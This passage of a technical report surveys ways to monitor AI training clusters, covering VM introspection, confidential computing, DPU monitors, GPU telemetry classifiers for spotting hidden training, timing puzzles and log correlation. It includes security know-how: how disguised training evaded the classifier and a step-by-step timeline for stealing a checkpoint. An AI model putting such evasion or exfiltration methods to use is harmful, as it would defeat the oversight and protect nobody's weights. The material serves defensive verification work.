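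The operator's staff are a separate risk, since anyone with administrator rights on the host can read guests' memory. Pitropakis and colleagues propose recording system calls on the host and the guests' hypercalls, which are requests from a guest to the hypervisor. Their system would send both to a separate auditing machine and compare them with sequences from known attacks. They describe a design but give no detection results. If a GPU is passed through to a guest, most of its work would produce no hypercalls for such a system to record.

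### Confidential virtual machines

A tenant may not want the operator to read its virtual machine's memory, which can contain data, passwords and parts of the model during training. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects this memory from the hypervisor.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that a separate security processor on the chip holds the encryption keys, which ordinary software can't read. The chip encrypts the guest's data before sending it to the memory modules. The design protects the guest's memory and registers even from someone who fully controls the hypervisor.

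Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hostile hypervisor from rearranging memory, for example by swapping one page for another. AMD's chips prevent this with a table that records the owner and status of every page of physical memory, as *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) describes. The processor checks the table and rejects invalid mappings.

Introspection then fails at the first step, because the monitor can't read the register that points to the page tables. If it reads the memory anyway, it gets encrypted bytes that it can't interpret even with a description of the kernel.

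GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the accelerator. In NVIDIA's version, the guest's driver and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data and commands that pass between them, and the GPU blocks the host's access to its protected memory. The operator also can no longer search the guest's memory for GPU commands or copy GPU memory through the host.

The host can still record which guest has which GPU, how much power the server draws, how much processor time the guest uses, and how much data the guest sends. It can also shut the guest down, since AMD's design doesn't guarantee that the guest will keep running. The design's guarantees also don't cover software bugs, invasive physical attacks, or side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

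The main benefit for the tenant is that neither the operator's staff nor anyone who breaks into the host can simply copy the weights from memory. In exchange, the tenant has to trust AMD's manufacturing, keys and firmware.

The encryption that stops a thief on the host from taking the weights also prevents the operator from examining a guest it has reason to suspect. An intruder who gets into a confidential guest through a stolen password or a software flaw can hide there from the operator's scans, as can a tenant who mines cryptocurrency or attacks other machines.

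Google handles this conflict by offering confidential machines and accepting that it can't scan them. Another operator might refuse to offer them, or might require tenants to run monitoring software in their guests and share the alerts, though a dishonest tenant could falsify the alerts.

### RealmEye's trusted monitor

A possible compromise is to put the monitor in a small piece of software that both sides can trust. Qu, Feng and colleagues built such a system for Arm's confidential virtual machines (*RealmEye*, 2026). Arm's Realm Management Monitor runs beneath the guest but is separate from the hypervisor. It manages the guest's memory and saves its registers whenever the guest stops running, so it already has the access that introspection needs.

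RealmEye adds the scanning code to this component. Each scan runs just before the guest resumes, so the guest can't change its memory during the scan. Google's service instead scans guests while they run, so a guest's kernel may be updating a list as the service reads it.

The hypervisor relays scan requests and results, but RealmEye encrypts the results for the tenant. A hostile hypervisor could still detect the requests and signal a rootkit to clean up before each scan. To prevent this, RealmEye has a mode in which the trusted component chooses the scan times and the hypervisor can't tell when a scan occurs.

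An earlier system, 00SEVen, does similar work on AMD processors. Qu and colleagues describe its monitor as running inside the guest at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. The monitor depends on the hypervisor to pass on every request, so it has no defense against such warnings. Qu and colleagues know of no public equivalent for Intel's confidential machines.

RealmEye was tested against Diamorphine, a Linux rootkit that hides processes and replaces entries in the system call table. The guest's own `ps` command no longer showed the hidden process, but RealmEye found it in the kernel's process list. RealmEye also flagged both altered system calls checked in the test, and it raised no false alarms on a clean guest.

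The test is narrow because it used only one rootkit, Diamorphine, which filters what programs like `ps` receive but leaves the kernel's process list intact. A rootkit that removed its process from that list could escape RealmEye's process check, though Google's comparison of two lists is designed to catch this.

All the tests ran on a simulator because no Arm hardware with these features was on sale. Listing 50 processes took about 1.2 million simulated processor cycles. Finding and checking the system call table took 192 million, since RealmEye had to search memory for the table. The simulator doesn't model the processor's caches, so these figures don't show how long a scan would pause a real guest. The prototype uses an encryption key written into its code. A production version would need to obtain one through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded.

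RealmEye doesn't cover GPUs, so it could find a hidden process in a training guest but couldn't determine what that process was computing on the GPU. Qu and colleagues mention two other projects, CAGE and ACAI, that extend Arm's protection to GPUs and other accelerators, but neither adds introspection.

The monitor's results also go to the tenant, and the operator passes them along only as encrypted data. This helps an honest tenant find an intruder, but it doesn't help an operator who suspects the tenant, unless the tenant agrees to share the results or to accept a version of the monitor that reports to both of them.

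### Monitoring from the network card

Where the operator has no hypervisor, as on a bare-metal server, it can put a monitor on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, for example, combines a fast network adapter with Arm processors and 32 gibibytes of memory, according to *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026).

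Like many other devices, a DPU can read the server's main memory without involving the server's processor. A program normally sets aside particular areas of memory for these transfers, as *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) describes for the older BlueField-2, but a security monitor needs to read all of main memory.

According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the company's monitor, DOCA Argus (unrelated to the two profilers of the same name), reads the server's memory from the DPU, interprets the kernel's records, and reports processes, files and network connections. One DPU can cover an entire server, so the example cluster would need 1,024. Argus faces the same semantic gap as a hypervisor, so it needs a map of the server's memory and a description of its kernel. An administrator who supplies these by hand has to replace them after each kernel update.

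Several of its alerts would help detect the theft of weights. It can report a hidden process, a program that wasn't in the original container, or a shell that somebody controls from another machine. It can also raise an alert when a TCP connection carries more than a set amount of data, which might catch a 204-gigabyte checkpoint leaving the cluster. That alert wouldn't cover a copy sent by RDMA, which doesn't use TCP connections in the kernel.

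The guide's list of events has no entry for GPU commands or GPU memory. Argus could report that a Python process had started on a server, but none of the listed events would show what the server's eight GPUs were doing for that process.

Another tool, App Shield, checks whether somebody has altered a running program. NVIDIA describes an example that computes fingerprints of the parts of a program that shouldn't change, then rechecks them at intervals. Livewire had a similar check in 2003, but App Shield's can run on a server with no hypervisor.

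In a post about its newer BlueField-4 cards, NVIDIA claims that its Argus software detects threats "up to 1,000x faster" than other monitors that need no software on the server, without affecting the performance of AI workloads. The guide also describes Argus as invisible to attackers.

The figure in published research is smaller. *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that its DPU monitor detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work. The monitor watched tens of guests at once from a BlueField-2 without slowing the server. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, but only one of the researchers works outside NVIDIA. The result also comes from a different system, so it can't confirm the larger claim.

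Researchers elsewhere have started to use the same tools. For example, a university poster by Albanna describes a monitor built on App Shield. But independent measurements of Argus are hard to find, and its effect on a large training run is not yet known.

Argus's events include commands that users type into a bash shell, and its process reports include full command lines, either of which could contain a password or the name of an unreleased model. NVIDIA's guide nevertheless states that Argus doesn't violate privacy because it takes information only from the kernel's records. The DPU also becomes an attractive target, since an intruder who controls it may be able to read everything in the server's main memory.

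A DPU is also outside a confidential virtual machine's trust boundary, so it should get only encrypted bytes if it tries to read the machine's private memory.

Version 3.2 of the Argus guide lists support only for x86 processors and reports tests only with the KVM hypervisor, though NVIDIA's later post claims support for Arm. Argus waits a set time between scans, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes during the wait.

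An operator needs a DPU most on bare metal, and NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) gives instructions for this case. The operator first has to keep the tenant from reconfiguring the card. *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (2023) notes that BlueField cards have a restricted mode that limits the server's access to them.

Restricting access to the card may not be enough, because the tenant still controls the server's memory settings. According to the guide, the server's IOMMU can block Argus's reads, but an administrator can change the server's startup settings to allow them. A tenant with root access could presumably reverse that change, or alter the kernel's records so that Argus misreads them. Argus reports an error if the reads fail, so the operator would at least know that it could no longer monitor the server,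 but Argus may report nothing unusual if the tenant has altered the records convincingly.

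## What do a GPU's own counters reveal?

A GPU's driver passes readings from the GPU's own sensors and counters to software on the server. An audit log has long gaps while the GPU is working, but these readings continue through them.

The basic way to get these readings is through NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library. NVIDIA's *Management SDK User Guide* describes it as a set of functions for monitoring and managing GPUs that work both on a virtualization host and inside a guest. Each query returns the current value, so the operator can choose how often to take readings. Once a second is enough for most of the uses below.

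NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) monitors whole fleets of GPUs. It offers most of the same readings and adds others, such as traffic over NVLink and the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. A companion program, DCGM Exporter, publishes the readings for a central monitoring system to collect.

These are the main counters:

| Counter | What it measures | What it leaves out |
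|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of recent time in which the GPU was running any function | How much of the chip the function used |
| Memory utilization | Share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | What it read or wrote |
| Memory used | Amount of GPU memory that programs have reserved | Whether it holds weights, data or nothing useful |
| Power draw | Electrical power in watts | Which calculation used it |
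| Temperature | Heat of the chip | Short bursts of work, because the chip warms slowly |
| Processor and memory clocks | Current speed of each | Whether the work at that speed is useful |
| PCIe traffic, sent and received | Data moving between the GPU and the rest of the server | The contents and the final destination |

None of a GPU's counters identifies the model or the data. Suppose two jobs train the same model, one on medical records and the other on novels. Each step multiplies matrices of the same size, so the two jobs draw almost the same power and use the same amount of memory. But a training job usually looks different from a chatbot, because training repeats one cycle for weeks, while a chatbot's work rises and falls with its users' requests.

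In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) read 20 NVML values ten times a second while a single GPU ran simple imitations of different workloads. Continuous matrix multiplication, which stood in for training, drew 349 watts at nearly 100% utilization. A program that attacked the GPU's memory cells also showed 100% utilization but drew only 237 watts. Copying data out of the GPU, which imitated weight theft, drew 34 watts, less than the 45 watts of an idle GPU.

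But some of their readings look wrong. The imitation theft repeatedly copied a one-gigabyte block for minutes, but the traffic counter averaged 603 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a single copy would have taken 27 minutes, so the counter probably missed most of the traffic. The imitation of cryptocurrency mining ran the same multiplication as the imitation of training, yet NVML reported 0% utilization for it. Benda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of mining, but a measurement fault could also explain it.

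NVIDIA's notices describe similar errors that involve no tampering. In some virtual GPU setups, an idle A100 can show 100% utilization, a problem NVIDIA still lists as open. In NVIDIA's example, the same GPU has no running processes and no memory in use, so a monitor that checked several counters together could spot the error. On some Windows hosts, busy virtual GPUs showed 0% utilization, according to NVIDIA's *19.0-19.4 Only* (2026). A later release fixed this problem.

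### Telling training from inference

An operator could try to hide a training run by declaring its GPUs as inference servers, which run finished models. A verifier would therefore need to distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether NVML readings are enough to do this.

The dataset contains 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else, and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 were idle GPUs or other work, such as scientific calculations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

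The classifier works as follows:

1. A monitor reads nine values once a second. They are the counters in the table above, with the two clocks and the two directions of PCIe traffic counted separately.
2. Software cuts the readings into 30-second windows, with a new window every 15 seconds.
3. It calculates 166 features of each window, including averages, how much the power varies, whether memory use is rising, and whether a pattern repeats.
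4. A random forest, which combines 400 decision trees, estimates the probability that the window came from training.

Features that describe change over time matter because a single level is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic different programs do for each byte they move to or from memory. Of 286 setups that weren't training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The version they recommend for deployment therefore separates training from inference using only patterns, ignoring absolute levels of power and memory.

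The classifier was tested only on runs it had not learned from. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows as training (its recall) and wrongly identified 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-positive rate).

The paper presents these figures as results for undisguised work, but they cover 1,396 runs, which must include nearly all of the disguised ones. It also reports 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs, which is hard to reconcile with the false-positive rate because every run that wasn't training was undisguised. Perhaps a classifier that has learned to catch disguised training also mistakes more inference for training.

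The classifier usually worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. When it was trained on eight of the nine models and tested on the ninth, it scored 100% on undisguised work for every model except the B200, where it scored above 99%. Results were weaker when it was trained on only one model. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one data center GPU and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer card and tested on a data center GPU. A verifier would therefore need training examples from several kinds of data center hardware.

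It would also need examples from larger systems. Each test ran on a single server with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari also say they didn't test inference for many simultaneous users, which is mostly what a cluster declared as inference servers would do.

Reading NVML has almost no effect on the job. In contrast, programs take 13 to 54 times as long to run under WAVE, a system cited by Rahman and Tajdari that checks inference with one of NVIDIA's detailed profilers.

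### Error rates for disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also designed ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the results. After five rounds of this, they had 20 families of disguises.

| Test | Disguised training that the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| Classifier had learned only from undisguised work | 0–100%, depending on the disguise |
| Classifier had learned from examples of the same disguise | 0% |
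| New disguise, evader without access to the classifier | 4.8% on average, 41% for the worst family |
| New disguise on several GPUs at once | 0.4% or less |
| New disguise, evader who had studied the previous classifier | 13% for one family, 57% for the other |
| Previous classifier, evader who had studied it | Up to 94% |

The low error rate for several GPUs is the most relevant to large training runs, though it comes from only four families of disguises. The last row is a reason to keep the classifier secret, but that is difficult if the operator needs to check that the verifier's software is fair.

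Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to keep the advantage because training needs more energy than inference. Training performs the same forward calculation as inference, then a backward one that takes about twice as much computation. It therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. But the counters don't measure how much text the GPU processed, so a verifier can't tell from total energy use alone whether the GPU trained on one million words or processed three million while answering questions. To hide training, an evader would still have to slow it down or spend more on computation.

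### When most alarms are false

Suppose an operator declares all 8,192 GPUs in the example cluster as inference servers, but the eight GPUs in one server are training a model. The classifier examines one 30-second window from each GPU. At the published rates, it makes these errors:

- Of the 8 training GPUs, it flags 8 × 0.989, or about 8.
- Of the 8,184 inference GPUs, it wrongly flags 8,184 × 0.0306, or about 250.

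Only 8 of the 258 alarms are right, or about 3%, whereas Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were right. The same classifier does worse here because training makes up much less of the work. Their rates imply that slightly more than half of the windows in their test came from training, compared with one in 1,024 here. If 800 of the GPUs were training, about 78% of the alarms would be right.

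The classifier outputs a probability, so a verifier could raise the alarm threshold. For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, one-thirtieth of the published figure, with the classifier still catching all eight GPUs. The published tests include only 537 non-training runs, too few to show whether that is possible. Even if the classifier labeled all of them correctly, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%, which would give 46 false alarms.

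The verifier could wait for more readings, since a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. For example, it could investigate only GPUs that the classifier flags three times in a row. How much this helps depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 8 | 250 | 3% |
| Three in a row, with independent errors | 8 | 0.2 | 97% |
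| Three in a row, if 90% of wrongly flagged GPUs are flagged again each time | 8 | 203 | 4% |

The last row is probably closer to reality, although the 90% is an assumption. An inference program that resembles training at one moment will probably still resemble it half a minute later, because it is running the same model with the same settings. If the classifier misjudges that program every time, a month of readings will only repeat the error. The study's overlapping windows add even less information because they share half their readings.

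Errors also cluster across GPUs. If one unusual chatbot runs on 200 GPUs, it could cause 200 of the 250 false alarms, and an investigator could clear all 200 by checking one program. A different kind of evidence, such as the scheduler's record of the job or its checkpoint writes, would help more than another minute of power readings because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### If someone can falsify the readings

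All of these error rates hold only if nobody can falsify the counters or send the monitor invented readings. Rahman and Tajdari consider two parties who might try to evade the monitor, a tenant and an operator.

In this threat model, the tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. That holds when the tenant runs containers on the operator's system, but not with bare metal or passthrough, where the tenant runs the GPU driver and can alter the NVML readings before the operator gets them.

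The operator could compare the GPU's counters with the power readings from the BMC. If a tenant's software reported eight idle GPUs while the server drew 5.6 kilowatts, something would be wrong. Rahman and Tajdari tried a similar comparison on a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt in the NVML reading corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts. A meter can confirm the total power this way, but not the other counters.

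An operator hiding a run also controls the BMC and could alter the readings. For this case, Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that protects and signs the readings. A verifier would need that hardware before it could rely on the classifier.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, instead assume that both the host and the GPU may be dishonest. They don't read any counters. A challenger sends the GPU a fresh puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should come late. They tested four kinds of puzzle:

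- A search puzzle makes the GPU try many inputs until one produces a suitable result. The time varies with luck, so the challenger needs many rounds.
- A delay puzzle is a chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order. Its timing is much more predictable.
- A matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, which do most of the work in large AI models.
- A memory puzzle requires the GPU to keep a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable times, the challenger asks for a calculation that depends on that data and on a new random number.

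The memory puzzle works because a GPU reads its own memory much faster than the server's. If another program needs the space and the random data has to move to the server's memory, the next answer is slow. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, slow answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer than fast ones, and the two were easy to tell apart across 550 measurements. When a language model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same GPU, part of the random data no longer fitted and the answers slowed noticeably.

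The other puzzles also took longer when a language model shared the GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But these puzzles have to run continuously. They used extra power and memory, and most of them noticeably slowed the legitimate work. The memory puzzle had little effect on power or speed because the challenger used it only at random moments, up to two minutes apart. However, it needs 60 gigabytes, which is three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, and few operators would give up that much on a GPU doing real work.

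The method therefore suits GPUs that are supposed to be idle. If an operator described 192 GPUs as spares, as in the earlier example of a concealed run, a verifier could ask the operator to fill most of their memory with random data. The verifier could then challenge the GPUs at random. A large training job would have trouble fitting into the remaining memory, though a smaller one might fit.

Monfared and colleagues don't set thresholds or report false-positive and false-negative rates, so nobody can yet repeat the base-rate calculation for their method. They tested the puzzles alongside models that were answering prompts rather than training. A slow answer suggests that something else is using the GPU but doesn't identify it. They also propose a check based on small rounding differences between types of GPU. It could reveal that a different type of GPU had solved the puzzle, but not that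 another GPU of the same type had.

### The DCGM Exporter flaw

The readings are also useful to outsiders. Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose DCGM Exporter anyone on the internet could read without a password. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that these servers had more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organizations.

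Each exporter reported every GPU's exact model, unique identifier, workload and errors. A competitor could use this to learn when a company was training and on how many GPUs, although it doesn't expose an AI model's weights or data. Lava found another 12,096 servers where a separate monitoring program, Node Exporter, published details of the network cards. Some also published the operating system's version, which an attacker could match with known weaknesses.

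A more serious problem affected about a quarter of the servers with an exposed DCGM Exporter, where the program's diagnostic pages also required no password. An attacker could send these pages so many requests at once that the exporter ran out of memory and crashed. The operator would then stop receiving the exporter's GPU metrics, and the strain on the server could slow the training job. Lava first suspected that operators had misconfigured the program, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official version.

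NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on 28 July 2026 and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. The flaw could allow denial of service and information disclosure, according to the description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known attacks when it was published. Version 4.8.2 of the exporter disables the diagnostic pages by default. However, an updated exporter still publishes its readings to anyone who can reach it, so Lava also advises operators to keep it on a private network.

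On rented servers, the customer may have to do this instead of the operator. The cloud provider Voltage Park had 71 servers with exposed DCGM Exporters, and it told Lava that its customers had installed all of the exporters.

AMD disclosed a flaw in its GPU metrics exporter that could let a remote attacker change the GPU's configuration and possibly put it out of service. AMD rated the flaw critical and has released fixed versions.

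## How are the records joined to find an intrusion?

A GPU's power readings can show that the chip is busy, but not who started the work or where the output went. An investigator looks for those details in the logs of systems around the job, such as the scheduler and storage. The main difficulty is matching entries across systems that record them differently.

### Five logs around the job

| Log | What an entry typically contains | What it leaves out |
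|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounting | Job number, account, assigned servers and GPUs, start and end times | What the program did |
| Kubernetes and cloud API logs | Account, requested action, target, source address, result | What happens inside the guest or container afterwards |
| Identity logs | Login, authentication method, source address, changes of role | Whether the account's owner is the person using it |
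| Storage access logs | Account, file or object, read or write, time | What the reader did with the data |
| Network flow records | Source and destination addresses, start and end times, number of bytes | The contents |

Guo and Tomlinson name two systems that assign work to servers. Slurm is common in clusters run like scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across many machines, is increasingly common in virtualized clusters. Requests to change anything in a Kubernetes cluster go through a central interface, which can log each one. If an administrator opens a command shell in a running container, the log records her account and the container's name but not what she then types, which the guest's own audit log may record.

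For rented infrastructure, a cloud API log similarly records each time somebody creates a virtual machine, copies a disk or opens a firewall port. Cloud providers generally log these changes automatically, but they often don't log individual file reads until the customer asks, because there are so many. A customer who never asked could find out who created the storage area for the checkpoints, but not who read the checkpoints.

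AI data centers keep much of their data in object storage, which has no folders and only two basic operations: PUT stores an object and GET fetches one. Each GET refers to one object, so the log is easy to interpret, but a checkpoint can consist of thousands of objects. If 8,000 GPUs each save an equal part of a two-terabyte checkpoint, each part is 250 megabytes, and copying the whole checkpoint leaves at least 8,000 log entries.

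Flow records resemble an itemized phone bill and are small enough to keep. Many switches examine only a sample of the packets, so the byte counts may be estimates.

A cluster that also answers users' requests needs a sixth log. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording queries, API calls and the model's responses, mainly to detect distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The attacker never opens a checkpoint, so the theft would not appear in the storage log.

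### From an address to a person

Suppose a flow record shows that the address 10.4.7.12 sent a large amount of data to an unknown destination at 02:20. An investigator might trace it like this:

1. The network's address assignments show that guest 5531 had that address at 02:20. Addresses change hands, so today's assignments could point to the wrong guest.
2. The hypervisor's records show that guest 5531 ran on server 412, and which eight GPUs it had. Each GPU has a permanent identifier that also appears in its power readings.
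3. The scheduler's records show that job 88213 occupied server 412 from 02:05 to 02:50, and which account submitted it.
4. The identity log shows that this account logged in at 01:50 from an address it had never used before.

The first three steps use the time as well as a name or number, so the servers' clocks have to agree. Servers usually synchronize them over the network to within a few milliseconds. If a storage server's clock ran 20 minutes slow, a checkpoint read at 02:14 would appear in its log at 01:54, before the job had started, and a search for reads by that job would miss it.

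The link between records is also lost when one system replaces an identifier with its own. A firewall that shares one public address among hundreds of servers may record only the public address. Training jobs often read storage through a shared service account, so the storage log shows the same account name whichever researcher submitted the job. An operator can prevent this by giving each job its own temporary credential that includes the job number.

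Entries from different logs need a common format before they can be joined. The Linux audit log gives the time as seconds since 1970 and labels the login ID `auid`. A cloud log might use a calendar date and call the account the `principal`. Collection software typically converts both to the same fields before anyone searches them. Gershon and colleagues report that engineers at IBM's Blue Vela cluster combine scheduler data with system and service logs to trace faults and improve anomaly detection. Records needed for internal audits go to a separate central store.

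### Rules and anomaly models

Once the logs share times, names and formats, software can check them continuously. The simplest method is a rule that somebody writes in advance:

```
IF    an account reads more than 100 GB of checkpoint files
AND   none of its jobs restarted in the last 30 minutes
AND   more than 10 GB then leaves the cluster from a server it is using
THEN  alert the security team
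```

The second line uses the scheduler's log to remove false alarms. At the failure rate estimated earlier, the example cluster has about four interruptions a day, and each restarted job reads its last checkpoint. A rule based only on the storage log would flag all of these reads. Backups and jobs that test the model also read checkpoints, and the third line excludes most of those reads.

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft for supercomputers, contains more access rules of this kind that a security team can check. It recommends that ordinary users reach only the compute servers that the scheduler has assigned to them, so a user's login on any other compute server should raise an alert. An ordinary user's login on a storage server should also raise an alert, since users are supposed to reach data only through the file system.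 The draft also recommends that administrators enter the management zone through an approved gateway and use a separate, ordinary account for their own computing jobs.

An anomaly model learns what is normal from past records. If an account has read about 50 gigabytes a day for months and suddenly reads two terabytes, the model flags it, even if nobody wrote a rule for that. But researchers change projects, and a new project can look like an intrusion. Guo and Tomlinson don't test any method, but they recommend watching for unusual access to data and models and unusual communication between processes. They also warn that the size of AI data centers and their frequent hardware failures make real-time detection difficult.

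As with repeated readings from the GPU classifier, combining two tests helps little if the same innocent activity triggers both. For example, a researcher who publishes a model has to read the whole checkpoint and send it out of the cluster, which can trigger both a test for checkpoint reads and a test for outbound transfers.

An approval record would resolve that case better than a third statistical test. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions, such as deploying a model. An operator could also require approval to export weights, and check every large outbound transfer against the list of approvals.

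Methods that detect faults can be too slow to detect theft. To find degraded connections inside its servers, IBM ran a small test every hour and raised an alert only if the average of 12 results was too low. Gershon and colleagues report that this effectively eliminated false alarms. But an intruder could finish a large theft before the second hourly test.

### When two layers disagree

An intruder who controls a guest can falsify the guest's log, but normally can't change the host's records or the counters on a network switch. A contradiction between the three sources can therefore reveal an intrusion even when each record looks normal by itself.

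| One record | Another record | Possible intrusion | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler lists a server as idle | Its BMC reports 5.6 kilowatts | A hidden job | A hardware test |
| The guest lists 40 processes | Introspection finds 41 | A hidden process | A process that started between the two readings |
| The storage log has no checkpoint reads | A switch counted 2 terabytes leaving the storage servers | An altered log, or direct access to the disks | A backup that bypasses the usual interface |
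| A job has reserved eight GPUs | The GPUs are idle while the server reads 2 terabytes | Theft disguised as a job | Data preparation |
| The identity log has no recent login | The guest's log shows someone typing commands | A backdoor or a stolen access token | A session opened days earlier |

Innocent causes of conflicting records are common enough to matter. IBM runs diagnostic tests that need a whole GPU when nobody else is using it, so a server that the scheduler lists as idle is sometimes drawing power because the operator intended it to. If the operator enters each test in the scheduler as a job, the two records agree, and the conflicts that remain deserve more attention.

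Old sessions are a problem especially on supercomputers. Guo and colleagues note in a 2025 draft that operators often set no time limit on sessions, because a forced logout can interrupt users' work. A user running commands today may therefore have logged in weeks ago. An operator who deletes identity logs after a week could be unable to tell a long session from a backdoor.

Comparisons of quantities need some tolerance. IBM measures its GPUs every five seconds but takes other system measurements only once a minute, so a short burst of work can appear in one set of measurements but not the other. Agreement between two logs is also weak evidence if the same administrator account can edit both.

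### Stealing a two-terabyte checkpoint

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each has two terabytes of weights, about ten times as much as the 102-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. Suppose an intruder has a researcher's password and wants only the weights, without the optimizer state. The theft might go like this, if the cluster's outbound connection carries 10 gigabits a second:

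| Time | What the intruder does | Records that should change | What looks unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | Logs in | Identity log | Unfamiliar address |
| 02:05 | Starts a job on one server | Scheduler, API log, the host's list of guests, the guest's audit log | A small job at an odd hour |
| 02:14 | Copies the checkpoint to the server's own disks | Storage log, storage network counters, the guest's audit log | Thousands of reads with no restart, and idle GPUs |
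| 02:20 | Starts sending it to an outside machine | Flow records, gateway log | A new destination and a very large transfer |
| 02:47 | Finishes, deletes the local copy and ends the job | The guest's audit log, scheduler | The job ends just after the transfer |

The copy at 02:14 requires 5.6 gigabytes a second for six minutes. A server in Blue Vela has two storage ports that together carry 100 gigabytes a second, so the copy wouldn't noticeably strain the network.

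The best time to stop the theft is between 02:14 and 02:20, before anything has left. The storage log and the scheduler's log are enough to show that an account is reading an entire checkpoint though no job has restarted. But stopping the theft in that window is possible only if both logs arrive within seconds and the system can block the account automatically.

Suppose the operator misses that chance. Flow records arrive every ten minutes, so the first alert comes at 02:30. The investigator then needs until 03:00 to rule out an innocent explanation and close the connection, by which time the intruder has had 40 minutes.

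| Outbound speed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Amount sent by 03:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 300 gigabytes (15%) |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 30 gigabytes (1.5%) |
| 5 megabits a second | 37 days | 1.5 gigabytes (less than 0.1%) |

An outbound limit of 100 megabits a second therefore gives the operator almost two days to notice, instead of 27 minutes. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on inbound and outbound gateways as an option for some high-security data centers, though they don't suggest a speed. They also consider logging essential on data transfer nodes, which move data between the cluster and outside storage. If those nodes are the only route out, a direct connection from a GPU server to the internet is suspicious at any speed.

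The limit has to cover the whole cluster. If it applied to each account separately, an intruder with ten stolen accounts could finish in 4.4 hours. The intruder could also compress the weights to four bits per parameter, which would lower their quality somewhat but reduce the file to 500 gigabytes and the time to 11 hours.

The limit also delays honest users, who would need four and a half hours to export the 204 gigabytes of the smaller model. That is tolerable if it happens a few times a year. A limit this low is impossible on the links between data centers that train one model together, because those links constantly carry huge volumes of training traffic. Guo and Tomlinson use Microsoft's dedicated fiber-optic network as an example of this arrangement. An operator would have to monitor such links in another way.

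A patient intruder could stay far below the limit. At 5 megabits a second, the theft comes to 54 gigabytes a day, or a little over 2 gigabytes an hour. The rule above might never trigger if it counted each hour separately. The operator would have to keep more than a month of records and add up the traffic to each destination over that period.

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an intruder. In this example, the operator can block the account and the connection while training continues. If the intruder had administrator rights on the training servers, the operator might have to stop the run and lose 8,192 GPU-hours for every hour of investigation.

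### How long to keep the records

The GPU classifier discussed earlier needs nine readings a second from each GPU. If each reading takes 16 bytes (eight for the time and eight for the value), the example cluster produces:

9 × 8,192 × 16 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 102 gigabytes a day

A full year of GPU readings comes to 37 terabytes before compression, a little over 1% of the nearly three petabytes of storage that Blue Vela started with. Heavy recording of system calls would produce about 4,000 times as much data, based on the earlier estimate of more than 400 terabytes a day. An operator therefore has room to keep GPU readings for years, but detailed system call records perhaps only for days.

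IBM's retention periods were much shorter in 2024. Blue Vela collected 1,180 metrics and reduced their detail as they aged.

| Age of the data | Detail IBM kept | How a 27-minute transfer would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Everything, with system readings once a minute | About 27 high readings |
| 30 to 90 days | One value every 5 minutes | 5 or 6 high readings |
| 90 days to a year | One value an hour | 1 or 2 raised readings |

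Gershon and colleagues list three models that IBM trained on its other cluster, Vela, in runs of 31, 38 and 46 days. Under Blue Vela's schedule, each run would have lost the full detail for its first day by the time it finished. By the end of the 46-day run, the first 16 days would have been reduced to five-minute values.

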